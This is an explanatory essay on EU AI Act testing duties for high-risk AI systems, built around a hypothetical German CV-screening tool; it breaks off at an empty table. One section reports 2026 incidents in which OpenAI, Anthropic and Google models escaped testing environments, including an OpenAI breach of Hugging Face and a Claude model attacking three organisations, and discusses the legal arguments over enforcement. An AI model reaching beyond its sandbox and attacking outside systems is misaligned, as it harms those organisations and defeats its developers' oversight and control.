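# Pre-release testing of AI systems across varied contexts under the EU AI Act

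## Who and what the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments adopted the final text in 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it. Its 113 articles, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *EU AI Act* (2024), cover subjects ranging from banned practices to the large models behind chatbots. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, among other changes.

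The Act is built like other EU product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, the legislator sets general requirements, and the manufacturer works out how to meet them, tests the product, assembles a file of evidence and signs a declaration, sometimes after an outside body has checked the work. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product to show that it has done all this. The AI Act applies this method to software, with the large addition that it protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as health and safety. A faulty lift injures people in much the same way in any country, but whether software treats people unfairly depends much more on where people use it and on whom. The range of contexts in a test therefore matters more for AI systems than for most products.

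### Providers and deployers

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority in a professional capacity. "Release" here covers both placing on the market (first supply in the EU) and putting into service (first use, including the provider's own). Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it if they release their systems in the EU.

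In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a German software company with sixty employees and an annual turnover of €20 million makes a CV-screening tool that scores applicants against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The company sells the tool to employers in Germany, Poland and Spain. The company is the provider and the employers are deployers. If a Spanish staffing agency began selling the same tool under its own brand, the agency would become the provider. Under the amended Article 25, the German company would then have to give the agency its technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it enough technical access to run tests.

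The provider must test a system before release. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. A software company in Germany must therefore find out before the first sale whether its hiring tool works on an employer's applicants in Kraków, even though the employer may know them far better.

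### The risk categories

A provider's obligations depend on what its AI system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps that make intimate images of people without their consent. The second level covers high-risk systems, which can go on sale only after meeting a long list of requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act largely does not regulate the remaining systems, which carry minimal or no risk.

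The testing duties concern the high-risk level, which a system can reach by two routes.

One route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates. The CV-screening tool is therefore high-risk, and the Commission uses CV-sorting software as its example for the employment area in its overview. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may count as high-risk even when a human makes the final decision,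 as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. This seems to weaken any argument that a tool is not high-risk because it only advises a recruiter. Article 6 allows exceptions for some minor uses, but a tool that scores and ranks applicants is unlikely to qualify.

The other route covers AI systems that are products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. These systems are high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before release. Software that looks for tumours in scans can qualify, because it may itself be a medical device that needs outside assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. It excludes systems that only add convenience or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

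The two sections of Annex I have different consequences for testing. Section A covers toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and several other product groups. The Act's own requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in these products, and the manufacturer shows compliance within the procedure its sector already uses. However, the Commission may limit particular requirements where the sector's law protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

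Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and other products with their own approval regimes. Few of the Act's articles apply to these products directly, and Article 9, which contains the duty to test, does not. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for each sector. A carmaker with an AI braking system will therefore face the testing requirements only through vehicle law, if at all. The European Union also moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, from Section A to Section B in the Omnibus, with a firmer instruction than for the other Section B sectors. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

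The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The duties apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it. All providers of such models must supply some documentation, with lighter requirements for open-source releases, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risks under Article 55. Both sets of rules can apply to a single product. If the German company built its CV tool on another company's language model, the model's maker would be responsible for the model and the German company for the tool.

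### From requirements to release

Suppose the German company plans to release its tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. It must first meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process in which the company identifies what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse, takes measures against it, and tests the tool. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data, including the test data. The company must write technical documentation (Article 11), build in automatic logging (Article 12) and supply instructions that state, among other things, the accuracy an employer can expect (Article 13). It must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand the ranking and disregard it (Article 14). Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management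 system, with written procedures for the tests it will run before, during and after development.

The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether it meets those requirements. For the CV tool and every other Annex III use outside biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment alone, which the Act calls internal control, and no outside body sees the tests before release. Biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to do this work, unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards. Products under Section A follow their own sector's procedure.

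If the tool passes the assessment, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds a digital CE mark and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. It may then sell the tool in all three markets on the basis of that one assessment, although the tool will read CVs in three languages, with different school certificates and different conventions about what applicants include.

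After release, the provider must collect experience from the tool's use and feed it back into its risk management. If the provider has reason to think the tool no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The tool must go through the conformity assessment again after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

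No article of the Act specifies how many test contexts, such as countries, languages or groups of applicants, the company must cover. The Act does require testing in the contexts that matter for a given system, but this duty is clear only when several provisions are read together. A parallel duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Provision | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | Providers must test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance |
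| Article 10 | Test data must take account of the setting in which the provider means the system to work |
| Article 15 | Systems must be accurate enough for their purpose and withstand errors, faults and attacks |
| Article 42 | Training and testing on data from the intended setting creates a presumption of meeting the Article 10 rule on settings |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing |
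| Article 60 | Providers may, under conditions, try out a high-risk system in the real world before release |

The obligations for high-risk systems are in Articles 9, 10 and 15. Articles 42 and 60 do not require testing. Under Article 42, a high-risk system trained and tested on data reflecting the setting where it will be used is presumed to meet the relevant data requirements in Article 10(4). Article 60 permits providers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release.

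### Dates and fines

As of December 2026, the duty to test high-risk systems does not yet apply. The German company could sell its CV tool today without testing it under Article 9, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply. Under the 2024 text, the duty would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. Special rules cover systems already on the market by those dates.

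The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and CE marking, later in the same chapter, have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says that for the following year providers of the most advanced models had to comply but the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. That period ended on 2 August 2026. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026)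 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

A provider that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of €60 million. Skipping the tests counts as a breach, because Article 16 obliges providers to make sure their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 9. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. The German company's maximum is therefore 3% of its €20 million turnover, or €600,000. Giving false or misleading information to an authority carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which for this company is €200,000.

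These are upper limits. Member states write the detailed penalty rules, and the authority that sets a fine must consider, among other things, the gravity of the breach, the number of people it affected and whether the provider was negligent. For general-purpose models, the Commission imposes the fines, also up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Losing its market may be a greater risk to a small provider than the fine, because a company that depends on one CV tool could lose far more than €600,000 if it had to withdraw it.

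## Which systems must be tested, and when

The duty to test depends on release, so the German company would not have to test the CV tool if it shelved the tool before first supplying it.

### What counts as release

Article 3 defines "making available on the market" as any supply of an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means the first such supply. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. This last term does not apply to general-purpose models.

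Suppose the German company offers the CV tool as a free beta on its website, where any recruiter in the EU can sign up. This almost certainly counts as placing the tool on the market. The company is supplying it for use, and attracting users for a later paid product is a commercial activity even if the beta is free. Calling it a beta has no legal effect, so the company must finish its tests before the beta opens.

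Smaller trials are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes three common kinds. Developers put unreleased models on public websites where users compare rival models' answers, send a random share of their existing users to a new version (an A/B test), or give selected business customers a "private preview". Schnurr finds the law unclear on all three. Counting every outside trial as a release would heavily burden companies that update their products often, but a very lenient reading would leave the Act with little effect. For a hiring tool, the best guide is probably what happens to the applicants. If an employer uses a preview version to reject real people, the tool is already doing the job its maker designed it for.

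A tool that never leaves the company that built it can also count as released. Suppose a large retailer builds software to rank applicants for its shop jobs and never sells it. The retailer puts the software into service when it first uses it in a real recruitment round, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes own use. The retailer is then both provider and deployer, and must have tested the software before that round. Running the software on last year's applications, after recruiters have made all the decisions, is still development.

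In a staged launch, the first sale in the EU sets the deadline for testing. Suppose the German company sells its tool in Germany in January 2028, in Poland in March and in Spain in June. The EU is a single market for this purpose, so the January sale counts as placing the tool on the market and the later sales only as making it available. If the instructions name all three countries from the start, the company must complete its Polish and Spanish tests by January too. It could instead limit the January instructions to Germany and run the other tests later, but adding each country would then change the intended purpose and might require a new conformity assessment.

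### The exemption for low-risk tasks

Some systems on the Annex III list escape the testing duty because they pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) limits this exemption to four kinds of task. In recruitment, they might look like this:

- a narrow procedural task, such as copying details from CVs into a standard form
- improving the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing a recruiter's letter
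- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a recruiter becoming stricter over time, without replacing or influencing the human assessment
- a preparatory task, such as translating a CV before a recruiter reads it

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it performs one of these tasks. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting their performance at work. The CV tool scores applicants, so the exemption does not apply to it.

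The provider makes this judgement itself, and the law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as a self-declaration. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance company A-LIGN, in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, expects most providers to get this judgement wrong. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines allow a provider to exempt part of a product only if that part is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The German company might be tempted to argue that the part of its tool that extracts work history from CVs is merely procedural, but that part would not qualify if it feeds the ranking. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

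A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in the EU database. National authorities can examine the decision under Article 80 and require the provider to comply if they disagree. But they first have to notice the system, and the Omnibus made this harder. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but no longer have to submit a summary of their grounds or a list of the countries where the system is available. A provider that wrongly exempts a system may therefore release it without any of the required tests, and the database entry will give little sign of the mistake.

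### Systems released before the rules apply

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus amended this cut-off to follow the postponed dates. The new text refers only to the date on which the chapter on high-risk systems applies, which on a natural reading is 2 December 2027 for the CV tool. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 still give the original Act's date of 2 August 2026.

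Systems intended for public authorities are exempt only temporarily. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. If the German company released its tool for city governments in 2027, it would have until that date to meet the requirements, while a version for private employers would have no such deadline.

The exemption gives providers a reason to release early. A company that releases a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 may never have to test it under Article 9, while a competitor that releases a nearly identical tool two days later must test it before the first sale. According to the Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, once a provider had lawfully released one unit of a system, later units of the same type and model would also be exempt as long as the design stayed the same. On that reading, one sale in November 2027 could exempt thousands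 of units sold in 2028. The postponement also gave providers of Annex III systems another 16 months to release products under the exemption.

The main argument for the exemption is legal certainty. Companies and their customers invested in these systems when no testing duty applied, and suddenly imposing one could force employers to stop using software they had bought lawfully. Some providers may no longer have the data or staff to reconstruct how they built an old system. The technical standards were also late, so even willing providers had no agreed way to test their systems. Most software changes often, which should bring many older systems under the Act within a few years.

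This argument is persuasive for a system released in 2020, but much less so for one released in late 2027, more than three years after the requirements became law. Legislators could also have protected existing investments without making the exemption permanent, as the 2030 deadline for public authorities shows. An untested tool that unfairly rejects a job applicant does the same harm whether the employer is private or public.

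How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Recital 177, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which requires the provider to assess the system again.

### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A separate exclusion covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) is compatible with the duty to test before release because the Act regulates what a provider must be able to show at release. The German company can run early experiments on its tool in any order and with any data it may lawfully use, but by the first sale it must have test results that satisfy Articles 9, 10 and 15.

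The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the requirements. If the German company wants to try the tool on current job applicants, it needs to follow the special rules for such trials. As Schnurr points out, these rules provide a legal route for high-risk systems, but there seems to be no equivalent for general-purpose models. For a model, it therefore matters only whether an activity falls within the exclusion.

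### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised questions about the limits of this exclusion. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September.

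On 14 October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Virkkunen named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

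Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, therefore, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

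The main legal argument against an investigation is that both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports a different view from a Commission official, who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

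The wording of the Act favours Scannell's argument on this point. Placing a system on the market requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks into another firm's systems is not supplying anything to that firm. Neither definition of release mentions effects on the market. The exception for real-world testing also gives the Commission little support, because it covers trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned for these agents to reach outside organisations.

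The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission told Soares that these duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would probably be strongest if the tested model was a version of one that the company already sold in the EU or later sold there. Article 2(8) remains a serious obstacle for a model that never reached the EU market.

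Legal experts do not agree on whether the AI Office can use its powers on unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that using the powers this way raises complex questions of interpretation. Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, some of its powers may have limited value. It can restrict or recall a model, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin notes that a provider can reply that it has already shut the model down and is using another.

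### When a provider must assess a system again

Under Article 3(23), a change that affects compliance or the intended purpose is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment. Anyone else who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a smaller change would count, such as using the system for every job the retailer advertises, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. Any of these could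 change who gets an interview, although lowering the score requires no new code or training data.

A provider can avoid some repeat assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The broader definition in Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes to other systems. Providers can therefore choose how much to include in the first assessment, as Schnurr notes. A wider assessment takes more work before release but allows more updates later without reassessment.

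Many small updates could add up to a very different system without any one of them being substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider checking for this periodically, but recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of "substantial". Still, the concern about discouraging improvements is reasonable, because some providers would put off fixing a known bias if the fix always meant a full reassessment.

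A change to one system can also make another less reliable. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. Its scores feed into a second system that suggests doses of anaesthetic and a third that monitors patients for complications on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it as planned and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The other two now receive scores outside the range on which their makers tested them, and may perform worse. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has modified the other two systems.

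Problems like this are a reason for post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. Providers must include a plan for this monitoring in the technical documentation. Under the amended Article 72(3), the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

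Monitoring can also reveal problems that arise without any change to the software. If Spain reformed its vocational certificates, the CV tool might start to undervalue applicants who hold the new ones. The German company would not need a new conformity assessment, because it had not modified the tool. But if the tool no longer met the requirements, the company would have to correct it, and the correction might itself be a substantial modification.

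### Replacing the language model in the CV tool

Suppose the German company built its tool on another company's language model and released it in January 2028. In the autumn, the model's maker announces it will retire that version, and the German company decides to switch to a newer one. Schnurr discusses a similar case in which a vendor replaces the model inside a hiring system and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether such a replacement is a substantial modification depends on whether the provider anticipated it in the first assessment.

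The company might state in the technical documentation that it can move to a newer version of the same model if the tool passes the original tests in all three languages. It would then have a good argument that it planned the change. Its argument would be much weaker if it had reserved the right to use any future model, since it could not have assessed the effects of a model that did not yet exist. The special rule for systems that keep learning is unlikely to help, because replacing a model is different from learning through use.

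If the company did not plan the change, it must run the tests again to find out whether the new model affects compliance. In this invented example, the company requires the tool's shortlisting decisions to match those of experienced recruiters at least 85% of the time.

| Language of CV | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 88% | 93% |
| Polish | 86% | 91% |
| Spanish | 87% | 80% |
| Average | 87% | 88% |

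The average has improved, but the tool now fails its own threshold in Spanish. The change affects compliance, so it is a substantial modification. The company must fix the problem and complete a new conformity assessment before it supplies the new version. If it had tested only in German, or looked only at the average, it would have missed the problem.

The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, so the company could probably reuse its checks of the logging system, for example. But a new language model can change almost every score the tool produces, so the company would need to repeat most of its tests of accuracy, bias and robustness.

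The model's maker might also update the model without changing its name, and the German company could miss the change. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. The German company would be wise to use its contract to require notice of updates, or to keep using the version it tested, because its test results may not hold for a different one.

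Changing the language model would matter more if the company had released the tool in 2027. The tool would then be exempt under Article 111(2), and a new model could count as a significant change in design and end the exemption. The company could not rely on having planned the change in an earlier conformity assessment, because the tool would never have undergone one. It would therefore have a reason to keep the old model, even if the new one treated applicants more fairly, at least until the old model's maker withdrew it.

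## How the intended purpose fixes the contexts to be tested

A provider's description of what its system is for determines most of what the provider has to test. The German company, for example, must test its CV tool in German, Polish and Spanish because it sells the tool for use in those languages.

### Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and actual use

The range of testing depends on two definitions in *Article 3*, from the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this use in the instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

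Misuse in this sense need not be malicious. Suppose the instructions for the CV tool say that it ranks applicants for office and warehouse jobs in three countries, and that a recruiter must review every application. A busy recruiter who rejects the bottom half of the list without reading those applications is misusing the tool, and so is an employer who connects it to software that sends rejections automatically. The company should foresee both, but it could hardly foresee a landlord using the tool to choose tenants.

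The company can learn how people actually use the tool only after release. Before then, it has to work from its own description and its predictions about users. If monitoring later showed that landlords were using the tool, Article 9(2)(c) would require the company to evaluate the risks.

White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of misuse for not explaining whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention counts. Article 3 seems to answer this by defining the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider". The Act offers no method for working out how much human behaviour a provider should foresee, which is a harder question.

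The intended purpose also determines what counts as a good test result. Article 3(18) defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the company can test each part of the description. Two kinds of job in three countries make six combinations. If the company added apprenticeships, there would be nine, and many of the new applicants would be teenagers. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18. The Act does not require a separate test for each combination, but the company would struggle to defend a test that included no Polish warehouse workers.

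### How Article 9 deals with misuse

Article 9(2) divides risk management into four steps. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse
- (c) evaluate other risks that may arise, based on data from post-market monitoring
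- (d) adopt measures to address the risks identified under point (a)

Misuse appears in point (b) but not in points (a) or (d). On a literal reading, the German company would have to estimate how much harm recruiters could do by rejecting applicants without reading their applications, but would not have to address it. This gap affects only risks that arise solely from misuse. If the tool undervalues older applicants, it also does so in normal use, so point (d) applies.

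Article 9(5) suggests a broader duty. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes point (b). Article 9(5) could still be read literally, as only explaining how to choose the measures under point (d) without extending them to further risks. But Recital 65 favours the broader reading, because it refers to mitigation measures for known and reasonably foreseeable risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help to interpret an unclear one. It would also be strange to require a company to evaluate a risk and then let it do nothing about it.

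Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also reads the Act broadly, as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. This reading is probably right, but the mismatch remains in the law because the European Union left Article 9 and both definitions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

Even on the broad reading, Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The German company could require recruiters to open a CV before rejecting the applicant, but it could not ensure that they read it with an open mind.

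The testing clause, Article 9(6), mentions only the intended purpose. Tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 9(8), the metrics and thresholds must also suit the intended purpose. Article 9(6) covers misuse indirectly, because it also requires providers to test systems to find the best risk management measures. If those measures must address foreseeable misuse, providers can hardly choose them without checking how the system behaves when people misuse it.

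The tests must show different things in different contexts. In Polish, a language the instructions cover, the company must show that the tool ranks applicants well. If an employer feeds it CVs in Portuguese, which the instructions do not cover, the company needs to show only that the remaining risk is acceptable. The simplest solution may be to make the tool refuse any language it does not support. The company would then need to test whether the tool recognises Portuguese, but not whether it ranks Portuguese speakers fairly.

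Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so a warning in the instructions cannot replace a fix that the provider could readily build. Providers must also tell deployers about foreseeable circumstances in which the system may pose risks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), a study of Articles 9 to 15, lists "unwanted misuse" among the sources of risk these articles address and links it to Article 13, which covers information for deployers.

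### Can providers choose their own test range?

These rules invite an objection:

1. Providers test a system against its intended purpose.
2. The provider writes the intended purpose.
3. The provider therefore decides how wide the testing is.

If this is right, the German company could save itself the cost of the Polish tests by deleting one word from its instructions.

The first premise is largely true, but the duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse adds contexts that the provider did not choose, because it depends on how people can be expected to behave. When a provider narrows the intended purpose, many of the uses it removes become foreseeable misuse. If Polish employers are likely to buy the tool anyway, the company must still evaluate what could go wrong in Polish, but it avoids the more expensive duty to show that the tool works well in Polish.

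A provider's sales materials are also evidence of an AI system's intended purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification say providers should describe the intended use with "no ambiguity" and make any limits clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. A provider cannot rule out a high-risk use in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote that use. National market surveillance authorities supervise the provider's assessment.

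The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), so the wording may change. The guidelines also concern whether a system is high-risk, not how to test it. But they note that the intended purpose matters for compliance with the requirements too, and it would be hard to justify reading the same definition differently for classification and testing. The larger weakness is that an authority would normally challenge the description only once employers were already using the tool.

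Providers choose much of their test range, within limits. This is reasonable, because no company could test hiring software for everything a customer might do with it. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) write in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that a provider's responsibility covers reasonably foreseeable applications but not arbitrary uses by deployers. They cite the Blue Guide, which requires manufacturers to provide protection for the conditions of use they can reasonably anticipate.

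A narrow description also reduces the provider's sales. If the German company leaves out Poland, it cannot advertise there, and a careful Polish employer will not buy a tool it could use only by breaking the instructions. This gives the company a strong commercial reason to include countries and languages, which customers notice, but little reason to include groups of applicants whom customers rarely think about. For example, a tool for "office jobs in Germany" will also process the CVs of people with Turkish school certificates and people returning to work after a long illness, but the company would lose few sales by never mentioning them.

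The objection is most convincing here, because the definition requires a specific context but does not say how specific. A provider can therefore describe its applicants in broad terms and report one overall result. Article 10(4) limits this freedom somewhat by requiring test data to reflect the setting where the system is meant to be used.

### A tool labelled "Germany only"

Suppose the German company runs short of time in late 2027. It tests the tool only on German CVs and writes "for use in Germany only" in the instructions. But its website has a Spanish version with prices for Spanish employers, and its sales staff demonstrate the tool in Warsaw.

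The instructions and the sales materials now describe different purposes. Article 3(12) does not give the instructions priority, and under the draft guidelines an isolated disclaimer does not outweigh the way a provider presents its product. An authority would have good grounds to conclude that the intended purpose includes use in Spain and Poland, and that the company released the tool without the tests Article 9(6) requires. The company would have a weak defence if it argued that its instructions were clear and that employers had a duty to follow them, because it had invited those employers to buy the tool.

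Now suppose the company does restrict the tool to Germany. It closes the Spanish website, stops the demonstrations and turns away foreign customers. It no longer has to show that the tool works for employers in Madrid, but German tests alone may still not be enough. A warehouse in Berlin receives applications from Poles and Spaniards, some with foreign certificates and some in other languages. These applicants fall within the intended purpose because "Germany only" limits where employers use the tool, not who applies.

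The company could narrow the purpose again, to German-language CVs. Using the tool on Polish-language CVs would then be a foreseeable misuse, and the tool would need some way to detect them and pass them to a human. It would still encounter Polish certificates, because many Polish applicants would write their CVs in German. A provider can exclude a country or a language by rewording the intended purpose, but it is much harder to exclude kinds of people who will predictably apply.

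### When a buyer becomes the provider

If an employer in Madrid obtained the "Germany only" tool and used it on Spanish applicants, it would breach its duty to follow the instructions. It would not necessarily have to test the tool itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

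- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The Madrid employer does not clearly fit any of these situations. It has not rebranded the tool, and the tool was already high-risk, which excludes the last one. A substantial modification requires a change to the system, and the employer has arguably changed only where the tool is used. This could leave nobody required to test the tool on Spanish applicants. If the employer retrained the tool on Spanish CVs, it would probably become the provider and have to run the tests.

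When a buyer becomes the provider, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. The 2024 text already required cooperation, and the Omnibus specified that the first provider must, where relevant, give targeted technical access, "including for testing and validation". Without access to the software, the new provider cannot easily repeat or extend tests. The first provider can still protect its trade secrets, so the two may dispute how much access is enough.

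A first provider is exempt from the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that others must not change its system into a high-risk one. The German company could not use this exception against the Spanish staffing agency that rebrands its tool, because the tool is high-risk from the start. The exception mainly helps companies that sell general software.

### A recruiter who uses a general chatbot

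If a recruiter in 2028 pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot does the same work as the CV tool, but it is much less clear who should have tested it for that work. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that "intended purpose" comes from product safety law and fits awkwardly with products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which have no single aim.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the answer depends on how the chatbot's maker presents it.

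| How the maker presents the chatbot | Is it high-risk when released? | Who must test it for recruitment? |
|---|---|---|
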